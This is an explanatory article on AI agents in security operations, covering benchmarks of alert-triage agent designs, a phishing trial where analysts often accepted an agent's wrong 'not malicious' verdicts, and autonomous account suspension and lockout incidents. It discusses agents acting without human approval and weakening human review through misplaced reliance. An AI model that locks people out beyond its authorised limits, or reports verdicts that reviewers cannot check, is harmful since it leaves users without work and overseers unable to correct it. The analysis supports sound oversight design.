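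The researchers tested the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in five setups. The simplest, Direct-Prompt, makes up to three searches and then decides. ReAct makes up to five, choosing each based on the results of the last. Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote. Self-Refine criticises its own decision and revises it. Chain-of-Verification writes questions to check its decision, answers them and then revises the decision.

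The simplest design did best but still closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Chain-of-Verification did worst, closing 70.2% of them while processing more than six times as much text per alert.

The designs that reviewed their own decisions introduced more errors than they fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and introduced 132 errors. In most cases where Self-Refine changed its decision, it had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the old ones. An instruction to "double-check before closing" may therefore add work without verifying the decision.

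Empty searches were a large part of the problem. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Across all five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding nothing, and 211 of those (18%) belonged to the attack. That is about the same share as among all alerts in the test, so the empty searches had given the agents no reason to close those alerts.

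In four of the five designs, the agents also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one. Closing should require more evidence than escalating, because an analyst will look again at an escalated alert but probably not at a closed one.

### Requiring a reason to close

Tsegai and colleagues then built an alternative called AIDA, which divides the work among four components. The Strategist chooses the searches and proposes a verdict. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records whether each one returned records, found nothing or failed. The Adversary is given the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for faults in the proposed verdict. The Judge then decides or asks for more evidence, for up to three rounds.

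AIDA has a higher standard for closing alerts than the other designs. The Judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it. For our saleswoman, a Tokyo trip in the calendar and a sign-in from her usual laptop would be positive evidence, but the absence of other alerts about her account would not.

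The model's instructions include an explicit value judgment that a missed attack does much more harm than an unnecessary escalation, and they direct the Strategist to "treat dismissal as the higher-stakes decision." They give no ratio, so a reader can't tell whether "much more" means five times or 500 times.

AIDA closed only seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. The best comparison is with Direct-Prompt, which sent analysts 135 alerts, 134 of them from the attack. AIDA sent 230, of which 218 were from the attack. Analysts reviewed 95 more alerts to catch 84 more from the attack, or about 1.1 extra reviews for each additional catch. Model costs rose from about $0.02 to $0.11 per alert.

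That is a very good trade-off, but it depends on how common attacks are. In real queues, far fewer than 18% of alerts are attacks. The next table assumes that both designs keep the same error rates as attacks become rarer, and that each review takes half an hour.

| Share of alerts that are real | Extra reviews per additional real alert caught | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.1 | 34 minutes |
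| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 290 | 145 hours |

If a missed intruder does 100 hours of harm, as assumed earlier, AIDA's higher standard is worthwhile when one alert in 1,000 is real, but not when one in 10,000 is. These figures are rough because Direct-Prompt's false-alarm rate is based on a single false alarm. But they suggest that a SOC where very few alerts are real should fix its noisiest detection rules before it raises the standard for closing alerts.

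### How much the benchmark proves

Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an intruder scanning a website for hidden pages and WordPress flaws. Only two concerned the intruder gaining administrator privileges, and AIDA closed one of them. The score counts both kinds equally, although a SOC would care far more about an administrator alert than about another scan alert. Many websites get scanned so often that a SOC might reasonably close scan alerts it knows are genuine.

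The sample was also easier than it looks. All 220 scanning alerts came from two detection rules, and neither rule fired on anything harmless in the sample. A playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 220 of the 225 with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Nobody could have been sure of that in advance, but it means the test provides little evidence of how well AIDA handles alerts whose meaning depends on context, such as the saleswoman's.

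AIDA's instructions happen to suit this sample because they state that a scanning alert is often the only sign of an attack, so empty searches don't make it harmless. The researchers adjusted the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario, which is normal practice but may have inflated the result. However, AIDA also did well on a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts there, with two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. The researchers reported no results for the five simpler designs on that scenario.

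The four-part structure may not be what reduced the misses. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full AIDA system. The other parts reduced false alarms from five to one and used more than five times as much text. In the main test, the Judge never requested another round of evidence. Most of the improvement in catching attacks may have come from the Strategist's instructions, although no test changed only those. If so, an organisation could get much of the benefit by writing a page about what closing an alert requires.

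GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so a current agent may well miss fewer attacks. The choice of model matters. Within AIDA, a small Llama model caught 9% of the attack alerts in the subset, while a Qwen model of similar size matched GPT-4.1.

The share of attacks an agent misses can also differ from the share of alerts it misses. All 225 alerts belonged to one campaign, and an analyst who received 134 of them would probably have noticed it. An agent that missed 40% of alerts at random would miss all six of the Irish warnings in only about one of 230 attacks. But errors aren't random. An agent that treats "the antivirus software handled it" as a reason to close an alert will close every alert to which that reason applies.

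Even a good standard leaves room for judgment about when an investigation is complete. In one example, AIDA's Strategist suspected an attack because an employee's account had logged in to email seven times in three minutes. The Judge closed the alert because all the logins came from one internal address, none had failed, and the account's history showed nothing else suspicious. The decision was right, because a mail client had probably kept reconnecting. But the attackers in Ireland used genuine accounts from inside the network, which can produce the same pattern. An organisation that fears such an attack might also require the agent to check that the employee's own computer made the connections.

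### Do people catch the agent's mistakes?

The obvious safeguard is to have a person check what the agent closes. The Microsoft phishing trial described by Bono is the best evidence on how well this works. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. An "aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A "blind" group of 59 got the emails in the same order but wasn't told that an agent had chosen it.

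The agent had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so the researchers added some. They relabelled some malicious emails as "not malicious", attaching the agent's explanation of a similar harmless email to each, and some harmless emails as malicious. Each queue contained one mistake of each kind.

| Email and agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the agent said so: analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |
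| Harmless, and the agent said so: analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, but the agent said malicious: analyst got it wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, but the agent said harmless: analyst got it wrong | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict were almost three times as likely to miss the attack as analysts who saw no verdict. Some of this reliance was sensible, because the researchers had told the aware group that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queues. The verdicts also helped them recognise harmless emails. But the reassurance was most misleading in the cases where a second opinion was supposed to help.

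Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, since the difference between 54% and 48% was not statistically significant and analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails when they had the agent. That is probably right, but the evidence is weak because each analyst saw only one false "malicious" verdict. The results are therefore also compatible with an increase in errors of about 25 percentage points.

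### Should anyone look at what the agent clears?

In October 2025, Microsoft's product closed the emails it judged harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono defends this arrangement, arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent about such emails, so reviewing them takes a lot of time and adds little protection. Bono also argues that closing them unseen lets analysts concentrate on real threats. When the agent made no mistakes, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. About 83% of that gain came from not having to read the emails the agent had cleared.

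The argument for closing emails unseen is strongest when the agent is nearly perfect. Microsoft's internal tests on larger samples suggest that the agent catches about 80% of malicious emails. At that rate, analysts who reviewed only the flagged emails would catch 70% of the malicious ones, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a difference of four points, which is not statistically significant. But a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss of a few points, so it doesn't show that closing emails unseen is safe.

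The same results can support the opposite conclusion. Analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had cleared, and if nobody looks, nobody catches any. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 100 are malicious. The agent flags 80 of those and clears the other 20 along with 880 harmless ones. Applying the trial's error rates to the 900 cleared emails gives these results:

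| Who reviews the cleared emails | Malicious emails still missed | Harmless emails called malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 9 | 123 |
| Analysts who don't see the verdict | 3 | 308 |

The best policy depends on how much worse the organisation considers a missed malicious email than a false alarm. Having people review every email with the agent's verdict visible causes about 11 false alarms for each extra malicious email caught. Hiding the verdict catches about six more, with roughly 32 additional false alarms for each. An organisation that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should let the agent close emails without human review, as Microsoft does. At 20 times, it should have people review them with the verdict visible, and at 50 times, it should hide the verdict. Counting the time needed to read 900 emails would further favour closing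 them without review.

Few organisations will want to read all 900, but they can check a random sample. The case for hiding the verdict is much stronger here, because the main purpose of a sample is to measure how often the agent is wrong. In this example, 2.2% of the cleared emails are malicious. Reviewers who saw the verdicts would find only about half of these emails, so they would underestimate the agent's error rate by nearly half.

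Hiding the agent's verdict from reviewers isn't enough, because reviewers also make mistakes. The control group wrongly called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, perhaps partly because the scoring rewarded caution. In a sample of 90 cleared emails, reviewers like these would object to about 32, and only about two of those would be malicious. An organisation that treated every objection as the agent's mistake would conclude that about a third of the cleared emails were attacks. Someone has to settle each disagreement by going back to the evidence, ideally without knowing which answer was the agent's.

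These figures come from phishing emails, which an analyst can judge in a few minutes. Checking a closed alert about a server takes longer, and the logs needed may be gone by then. A reviewer of such alerts should also be able to run new searches. If the agent searched in the wrong place, the records it retrieved will mislead a reviewer who sees nothing else, even when the agent's verdict is hidden.

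### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Another possible safeguard is to make whoever closes an alert explain why. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested how well people do this by giving 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC 30 minutes to judge six cases from that SOC's records. The analysts could use their usual tools but not AI, so the study can't show whether people rely too much on an agent.

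The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right, or 83%. They explained 57 of those 60, but only 22 of the explanations, or 39%, identified the real cause. In one case, 11 of the 12 analysts correctly judged that connections from developers' computers were harmless, but only one could explain that a firewall rule specifically allowed them. Some of the others confirmed that the traffic had just felt normal. That instinct was right here, but an analyst who relies on it may also close the alert when an intruder on a developer's computer connects to somewhere the rule doesn't cover.

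Two of the six cases were real threats that security tools had already blocked, and the analysts recognised them in 19 of 24 attempts. Three analysts dismissed an alert about a computer trying to contact a server that criminals use to control infected machines. One of the study's weakest participants explained a decision with the words "action was prevented, it is OK", the same reasoning that reassured Hospital C.

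Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted how well participants explained their decisions. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning. The best analysts compared several fields in the logs and looked up the machines in the SOC's asset database. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was available, and they had struggled to find it in time.

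The study was small, and the marking was strict. An answer such as "this is suspicious" didn't count, and some analysts may have understood more than they wrote in five minutes per case. Moosmann and colleagues don't claim that the results apply to other SOCs. Still, the results are a reason not to treat human decisions as the correct answers when testing or training an agent, especially if nobody has checked the reasons behind those decisions.

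An agent will always produce an explanation, and it will usually sound better than one a tired analyst typed in a hurry. That makes it more important to ask for something a reviewer can check. A closing note could list the searches the agent ran, the period each covered, the results, and the specific harmless cause. If the note says "a firewall rule allows developers to make this connection" instead of "consistent with normal activity", the reviewer can look up the rule and see whether it covers that computer and destination.

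## Suspending an account or isolating a machine without asking

An agent that wrongly suspends an account immediately stops someone from working, while a wrongly closed alert may cause no visible harm for weeks. The usual argument for letting agents suspend accounts anyway is that attackers move within minutes and staff can undo a suspension later.

### Why not wait for a human?

Microsoft's best example of the speed of Defender's automatic attack disruption comes from QNET, a direct-selling company. Microsoft says an employee opened a malicious file, and two detections fired at 09:23:20. Defender took 102 seconds to connect the alerts and choose a response, then 26 more to cut the computer off from the network. Microsoft reports no malicious activity on the computer after that. It argues that waiting for a human could have let the attacker steal credentials. That is plausible, but nobody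 knows what this attacker would have done with another ten minutes.

An attack can threaten far more than one computer. Microsoft (2026) describes an attacker who tried to spread ransomware through a large educational institution by abusing the system that manages its computers. Defender intervened before the attacker deployed the ransomware. The institution had a couple of thousand devices, so wrongly isolating a few would have done little harm compared with letting the ransomware spread.

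Microsoft's older page *Disrupting Attacks in Real Time* describes attackers who start moving to other machines within 72 minutes of a victim's click. An analyst on duty can respond in that time, but not one who is off until 08:00. AI has probably made attackers faster since then, and Aubley (2026) concludes in *Autonomous AI Defense* that it is time to take defensive AI "off the leash".

But an analyst will usually review the case, so the agent is only deciding what happens until then. Suspending the account keeps an innocent user locked out until the review, while waiting lets an intruder stay active. The table applies the threshold formula to some made-up figures, with harm again measured in hours of work.

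| Type of attack | Analyst reviews after | Harm if an intruder stays active | Harm if an innocent user is locked out | Suspend first above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual theft | 10 minutes | 5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Gradual theft | 6 hours | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Theft of most files within minutes | 10 minutes | 60 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| Preparation for ransomware | 10 minutes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Preparation for ransomware | 6 hours | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

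Having no analyst on duty at night strengthens the case for acting without asking when the threat is ransomware, but not when it is gradual theft. Waiting ten minutes for an analyst during a ransomware attack does little harm, but waiting six hours can be disastrous. With gradual theft, the agent needs to be as confident at night as during the day before it acts, because a wrongful lockout would last until morning, as the theft would. An organisation that pays for a night analyst therefore has less need to let its agent act alone, and its staff spend less time locked out by mistake.

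### Steps short of suspension

The agent can take a step short of suspending the account, such as ending the user's sessions. An application that stays signed in holds a refresh token, which lets it renew its access without asking for a password. An administrator or an agent can void every refresh token issued before a certain time, so that the user has to sign in again. Some applications may keep working for about an hour, because they don't check whether the access they already granted is still valid.

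Revoking an account's active sessions locks out an intruder who stole only a token. An intruder who stole the password can sign in again unless the agent also requires something the intruder lacks, such as a security key.

Microsoft's "contain user" action is another intermediate step. According to Microsoft, it leaves the account enabled but restricts its use on company machines that Defender protects. It can stop an intruder from moving between machines but would probably do little to stop someone from downloading client files from a cloud service.

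| Action | What an intruder can still do | What an innocent user loses |
|---|---|---|
| End sessions | Sign in again with a stolen password | A minute or two |
| Require fresh authentication | Continue if they control the user's phone or key | A minute or two, or all access if the check fails |
| Contain user | Use cloud services | Some connections to company machines |
| Suspend the account | Keep running malicious programs on an infected machine | All work that needs the account |
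| Isolate the machine | Use stolen passwords from elsewhere | Nearly all network access from that machine |

Ending the saleswoman's sessions and requiring her security key would lock out most strangers with little inconvenience to her. The agent could also pause large downloads until she passes this check. She can then give her presentation, although the firm may still want to ask why she needed so many files.

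The case for isolating a computer is stronger when a malicious program is already running on it, because ending the user's sessions won't stop the program. The employee may also be able to keep working on another machine. That isn't possible for a nurse whose ward has only one working computer, so the agent needs to know what a machine is used for before isolating it.

### Which accounts and machines are off limits?

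Microsoft is more cautious with critical machines than with workstations. In an older TechRepublic article, *Microsoft Defender 365*, a Microsoft manager named Tamir warned that isolating machines by mistake would disrupt operations "significantly". At that time, Defender took no action on key systems. It now also contains compromised critical machines, but tries to block only the traffic that spreads the attack. Full automatic isolation, still in preview in May 2026, covers only workstations.

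Customers can exempt particular users, groups of machines and internet addresses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because each exemption leaves a gap in protection. Customers who want to turn off the whole feature must open a support case and briefly explain why.

The settings for machines are easy to misread. According to Microsoft's setup guide, attack disruption can act without approval at the Semi levels. These include "Semi - require approval for all folders", which the page on exclusions describes as requiring approval for every remediation action. A hospital that chose this setting to keep a human in control could find that Defender had isolated a computer by itself. To prevent that, it has to choose "No automated response", which also turns off automated investigation for those machines.

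An organisation should have at least one emergency administrator account that the agent cannot disable. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a SANS Institute student's laboratory test in which automatic containment disabled every account, including the administrator's. An exempt account is also a target for attackers, so the organisation should keep the account's credentials offline and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it.

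### What the vendors' accuracy figures leave out

Microsoft did not explain the 99% confidence figure in its November posts, but its overview of attack disruption defines confidence as the detectors' precision, which is the share of detections that are real attacks. Microsoft says it keeps this precision at 99% or higher.

Precision is an average over all the cases Defender acts on, so it doesn't show how likely an attack must be before Defender acts. Suppose Defender acts on 950 cases that are certain to be attacks and 50 that are each 80% likely to be. Its precision is 99%, but its threshold is at most 80%. A 99% threshold would imply that acting wrongly is 99 times as bad as failing to act on a real attack, but 99% precision doesn't imply that.

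The figure also counts detections rather than people. Defender can correctly detect an attack and still disable an innocent colleague's account along with the intruder's. Microsoft decides which detections count as correct, and its overview doesn't report how many people Defender has wrongly locked out or for how long. An average also doesn't show whether the errors happen together. At 68,000 disruptions a month, about 8,000 wrongful ones could all happen on one day without lowering the yearly figure below 99%.

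Blackpoint Cyber discloses less about the agent it released in July 2026. The agent acts on patterns such as suspicious logins and suspicious inbox rules, which intruders often create to hide their emails from an account's owner. Its fastest containment took 21 seconds. Before the agent acted alone, it ran alongside human analysts until its recommendations "consistently matched" theirs. This agreement is good evidence of the agent's accuracy only if the analysts were usually right.

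The announcement gives no false positive rate, no list of possible exemptions and no procedure for restoring access. Blackpoint says it disrupted a compromised cloud account every 18 minutes in 2025, or about 29,000 in the year. If the agent correctly suspended that many accounts a year and 1% of its total suspensions were wrong, it would also lock out about 300 innocent people, or more than 3,000 if 10% were wrong. A managed service provider should ask for the false positive rate before it turns the agent on for all its clients.

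### The Microsoft Entra lockouts of April 2025

On Friday 18 April 2025, Microsoft discovered that it had been logging some users' refresh tokens internally, when it should have logged only information about the tokens. It had no sign that anybody had misused them, but it voided them as a precaution. By itself, voiding the tokens would only have made people sign in again.

But the process also generated alerts that the users' passwords might have leaked. Entra rated many of these users as high risk, and their accounts stopped working. One administrator saw error code 53003, which means that a conditional access policy had blocked the sign-in. Customers set these policies in advance to control what happens to risky users. Microsoft's alerts were mistaken, but the customers' own policies locked users out before anybody could check them.

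*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a block discovered on Saturday morning, when the Teams messaging app couldn't sign in. The audit log showed that a component called MACE Credential Revocation had appeared at 05:00:42 UTC and voided the account's tokens within about a minute. In its statement, Microsoft dated the alerts to Sunday, between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC, and nobody seems to have explained the discrepancy.

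Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a total number of lockouts. BleepingComputer collected reports from Reddit, including one from a managed service provider that had lost access to about a third of its own accounts. A security provider reported more than 20,000 notifications overnight from different customers. These figures are unverified, and a notification isn't necessarily a lockout.

Administrators had good reasons to doubt the alerts. The accounts showed no suspicious sign-ins and did not appear in a public database of stolen passwords. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that even people who signed in without passwords lost access. But Entra's service health page showed no problem, and Microsoft's support staff gave conflicting explanations. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users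 out of their accounts* (2025) reports that one customer heard about a regional outage that nobody had logged. Microsoft later told TechRadar that it had generated the alerts inadvertently and had notified every affected customer.

Administrators could restore access by marking users as safe or resetting their passwords. The Office 365 for IT Pros writer regained access through a self-service password reset. Petri recommends checking when Entra last updated each user's risk and clearing only the accounts that this error affected. At two minutes each, checking 20,000 alerts would take 667 hours. Clearing them all at once would be much faster but could let a real intruder back in.

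The component was an automated credential check that no source describes as an AI agent, but an agent that trusted the "leaked credentials" label would have made the same mistake. A limit on automatic suspensions would have reduced the damage. Suppose a firm of 900 people lets its agent suspend five accounts an hour and requires fresh authentication for any others it flags. If a third of the firm's accounts suddenly looked compromised, five people would lose access and 295 would have to authenticate again. The limit could slow the response to a real mass attack, but an event that large needs a human's attention anyway.

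### Restoring access doesn't undo the harm

Much can remain broken after a mistaken suspension is reversed. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud automatically suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts software for about three million users. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) says that Google restored access to the account at 22:29 UTC, nine minutes after the recorded time of the suspension and 19 minutes after Railway noticed the first failures. The outage still lasted about eight hours.

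Railway's disks, servers and network each needed separate repairs. Its services on Amazon's cloud and its own hardware kept running but became unreachable because the directory needed to find them was on Google's cloud. When the systems came back, GitHub, a code-hosting site, limited Railway's connections because of the burst of repeated requests, which blocked some logins again. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) adds that Railway's customers couldn't reach their own backups, and that one hurriedly moved its business to another provider.

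Railway accepted responsibility for depending so heavily on one supplier, but said Google had suspended its account incorrectly and without warning. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Google had seen a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and had warned affected users. The two versions conflict, and Google hadn't publicly explained why it included Railway.

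In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, whose staff lost access to data and workflows they kept in Claude. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic restored the accounts after 15 hours and that the only apparent explanation was a false positive. Users normally appealed through an online form, and some at other organizations complained of waiting months for a reply. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the suspension to automated safeguards.

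In both cases a supplier was policing its customers, and it isn't clear that an AI agent made either decision. There doesn't seem to be a well-documented public case from 2026 in which a SOC's AI agent wrongly suspended employees' accounts. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an employer has little reason to publicise a lockout that affected only its own staff.

Employees can suffer the same kind of lasting loss on a smaller scale. If the London help desk reopens at 08:00, the saleswoman in Tokyo can't get help until late afternoon, after she has missed her presentation. If a payroll clerk loses access for 40 minutes before the bank's deadline, 300 colleagues may be paid late. An agency nurse who can't sign in may lose a shift. The log would record each suspension as reversed, but restoring access would not undo these losses.

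Suspension is still easier to reverse than theft, so this objection doesn't rule out autonomous action. But any estimate of the harm from a wrongful lockout should include the deadlines and opportunities that pass before the person can work normally again. An employer can also reduce that harm, for example by giving the saleswoman a temporary account that holds her slides but no client files.

### Notice, appeal and what happens if nobody answers

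A suspended user can't read an explanation sent to the suspended account, so the agent should text or phone them with the time of the suspension and a number to call. An intruder can already tell from the suspension that the firm has noticed them, so the notice doesn't reveal that. The case for delaying notice is stronger when the firm suspects the account's owner and needs to preserve evidence.

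Analysts also need to be told about automatic actions. CSO Online describes an incident in spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a fake website. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The analysts didn't realise Defender had done this, thought an attack was spreading and called in senior security managers. A message listing the automatic actions would probably have prevented the emergency.

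Microsoft lets security staff use the incident page or a central list of actions to re-enable a user or release a machine, but this helps only if someone with permission is available. Whoever takes a call about a lockout also has to verify the caller's identity, because intruders call help desks pretending to be locked-out employees. The person deciding the appeal should re-examine the evidence, not just repeat the agent's explanation.

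iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that Defender reconnects an isolated machine after a set period, even if nobody responds. This limits the disruption to the business if staff forget the machine, but the machine could still be infected. Microsoft mentions no similar time limit for disabled accounts, so an innocent user may have to wait until somebody re-enables theirs.

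A firm can set its agent to take a middle course between keeping an account suspended and fully restoring it. If nobody has reviewed a suspension within an hour, for example, the agent could phone a second person. After three hours, it could let the user back in with a security key but keep client files locked. This would be too lenient if the agent had found strong evidence of an attack, such as a password reset from the intruder's device, and too strict if the user were a clinician on duty.

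Other software can restore access by accident. Microsoft warns that some organisations run scripts to keep every current employee's account enabled, and such a script could let an intruder back in during an attack.

### What rights does a suspended employee have?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An employer can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the employee, if a law authorises it, or if the employee explicitly consents. Consent is rarely a safe basis at work, because employees may not feel free to refuse. When an employer relies on the contract or consent, the employee can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

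Blackpoint's agent suspends accounts without human involvement, so its decisions are solely automated. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers them also depends on how significant their effects are. In 2021, an Amsterdam court ruled that it didn't cover temporary blocks that Uber had automatically placed on drivers' accounts after signs of fraud, because the blocks had no lasting effect. In 2023, an appeal court ruled that it did cover permanent deactivations, because Uber's human review was little more than symbolic. A ten-minute lockout is therefore unlikely to be covered, but one that costs somebody a week's earnings might be.

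A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a human is involved. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An account suspension may likewise count as automated if an analyst approves every one within seconds.

Under Recital 49 of the GDPR, processing personal data for network security is a legitimate interest when it is strictly necessary and proportionate. Employers can cite this recital to justify checking sign-in records. But a recital only helps to interpret the law, and this one creates no exception to Article 22.

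In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Until that becomes law, an employer with analysts on duty will find it harder to argue that its agent had to act alone. By contrast, a separate EU directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend the account of somebody who works through a platform such as Uber, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The directive doesn't cover ordinary office staff, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement it.

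The saleswoman's employer is in Britain, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules that took effect in February 2026. Employers can now make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits if they use sensitive information such as health data. They must still tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. The Act also writes network security into the law itself as an example of a legitimate interest, while the EU mentions it only in a recital.

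Employment law may offer more practical help. A British employee who is ready to work is generally still owed basic pay while the employer's system locks them out. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, recommends considering alternatives before suspending somebody from work, so a manager should make that decision separately from suspending the account. In Germany, an elected works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff behaviour, which gives employees some influence over the agent's rules before anybody loses access.

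Workers with less secure contracts have weaker protection. In most of the United States, an employer that sends an hourly worker home after a lockout generally owes only the hours worked, although some states require a minimum payment for showing up. Even in Britain, the saleswoman probably can't claim commission on a sale she never made unless her contract provides for it.

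## Writing the judgments down: defaults, instructions and learned feedback

The saleswoman's employer can't explain her lockout or change the rule that caused it unless someone can find that rule. It could be a vendor's setting, a line in a prompt, or an unwritten habit the agent picked up from analysts' past decisions.

### Six ways a judgment gets into an agent

| Route | Who usually controls it | How a customer can inspect it |
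|---|---|---|
| Vendor default | The vendor, until the customer changes it | Read the settings and documentation |
| Playbook rule | The customer's engineers or its service provider | Read the branches |
| Natural-language instruction | Whoever writes the prompt, often the vendor | Read it if the vendor shows it, then test how the agent interprets it |
| Stored note about the organisation | Analysts and administrators | Read the agent's memory |
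| Labels from past decisions | The analysts who decided, and whoever selected the training data | Re-examine a sample of the cases |
| The model's own training | The company that trained the model | Test the agent's behaviour |

Even the list of possible answers can contain a judgment. Analysts can teach Microsoft's triage agent that an email is phishing or that it isn't malicious, but they can't teach it that a case was too uncertain to call.

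Model training is the hardest route to inspect. In the AIDA test, two models of similar size produced very different results from the same instructions. A vendor can therefore change a customer's policy just by updating its model, so the customer should record which model it approved.

### How an analyst's correction becomes a lesson

Stored notes are easier to follow because Microsoft documents each step. When an analyst disagrees with the agent's verdict on a reported email, they change the classification and type a reason. By default, the reason goes only into an audit record. If the analyst ticks a box to teach the agent, the software turns the reason into a general "lesson", checks that it is relevant and doesn't conflict with earlier lessons, and shows it to the analyst for approval. The agent then uses the saved lesson as supporting evidence when similar emails arrive.

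Microsoft advises analysts to write specific lessons for the agent. A lesson that file-sharing emails should come only from "authorized providers" can fail because it doesn't name them, while one that names Contoso.com gives the agent something to check. But if some of the firm's clients use a different file-sharing service, the more specific lesson may lead the agent to treat their emails as phishing. An analyst would have set that policy while correcting one email, perhaps without asking anyone who deals with clients.

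Lessons are easier to add than to remove. Any analyst with the same permissions as the agent can add one, but only a security administrator can reject one, and administrators have to handle lessons individually. At two minutes each, reviewing 500 lessons would take almost 17 hours. If a new lesson conflicts with an old one, the old one stays in effect by default, because somebody has to either rewrite the new one or get an administrator to reject the old one.

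Microsoft keeps a useful record of each lesson, including the analyst's name and original words, the date and the alert that prompted it. However, its documentation mentions no expiry date for lessons, and removing the agent deletes them all. The performance metrics it lists cover the agent's activity, speed and computing use, but not its errors, so a manager who relied on them wouldn't notice if a lesson made the verdicts worse.

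None of this would help the saleswoman yet. The agent learns only from corrections to email and collaboration alerts, and the few identity alerts it handles don't include a first sign-in from a new country.

### When a shortcut becomes policy

Analysts can also teach an agent without meaning to. Blackpoint retrains its model on analysts' decisions, and Wei and colleagues describe an earlier system, AACT, that closes harmless alerts automatically by imitating analysts' actions. This works if the analysts were right, but if they took shortcuts, the system learns to take them too.

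Suppose a SOC gets 1,000 alerts of one type in a year, and ten are real attacks. The day shift investigates 400 and finds four attacks. The night shift is exhausted and closes the other 600 without looking, including six real attacks. The records show four attacks in 1,000 alerts, or 0.4%, when the true figure is 1%. On the earlier figures, escalating an alert is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above about 0.5%, so an agent trained on these records would close every alert of this type. With nobody investigating, the records would then show no attacks unless a victim came forward, and closing the alerts would seem more justified each year.

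An agent that also considered the time of day would do better during the day but still fail at night. It would learn that none of the 600 night alerts was real and would close an alert that arrived at 02:00 for that reason alone.

This worry is realistic because of how security data is labeled. Wei and colleagues built a dataset of several thousand investigations from working SOCs and used the analysts' final verdicts as the correct answers, but they don't report how often the analysts were right. They also class "Undetermined", which means there was too little evidence, as a type of non-actionable alert. That may accurately describe what the analysts did, but an agent trained on the two main labels could learn to treat missing evidence as a reason to close an alert, which is the opposite of AIDA's rule.

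An agent can also influence the labels it later learns from. Analysts in Bono's phishing trial often accepted the agent's wrong "not malicious" verdicts. If the agent trained on their answers, almost half of the attacks it missed would be labeled "not malicious" in its training data. Nobody seems to have published a study of a triage agent over several rounds of such training, so the size of this effect in practice is unclear.

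The simplest remedy is to record "closed without investigation" as a separate outcome and leave those cases out of the training data. In the example, that leaves only 400 alerts, but they give the correct rate of 1%.

### Rules, costs and principles

An organisation that wants to state its judgments openly can use fixed rules, numerical costs or written principles.

| | Predictability | Coverage of new cases | Ease of inspection |
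|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | High | Poor | Easy to read, though the reason for it may be missing |
| Numerical cost | High if the probability estimates are consistent | Good if someone can estimate the harm | Easy to recalculate, but the figure may be a guess |
| Written principle | Lower, because models interpret words differently | Best | Easy to read, but hard to confirm that the agent follows it |

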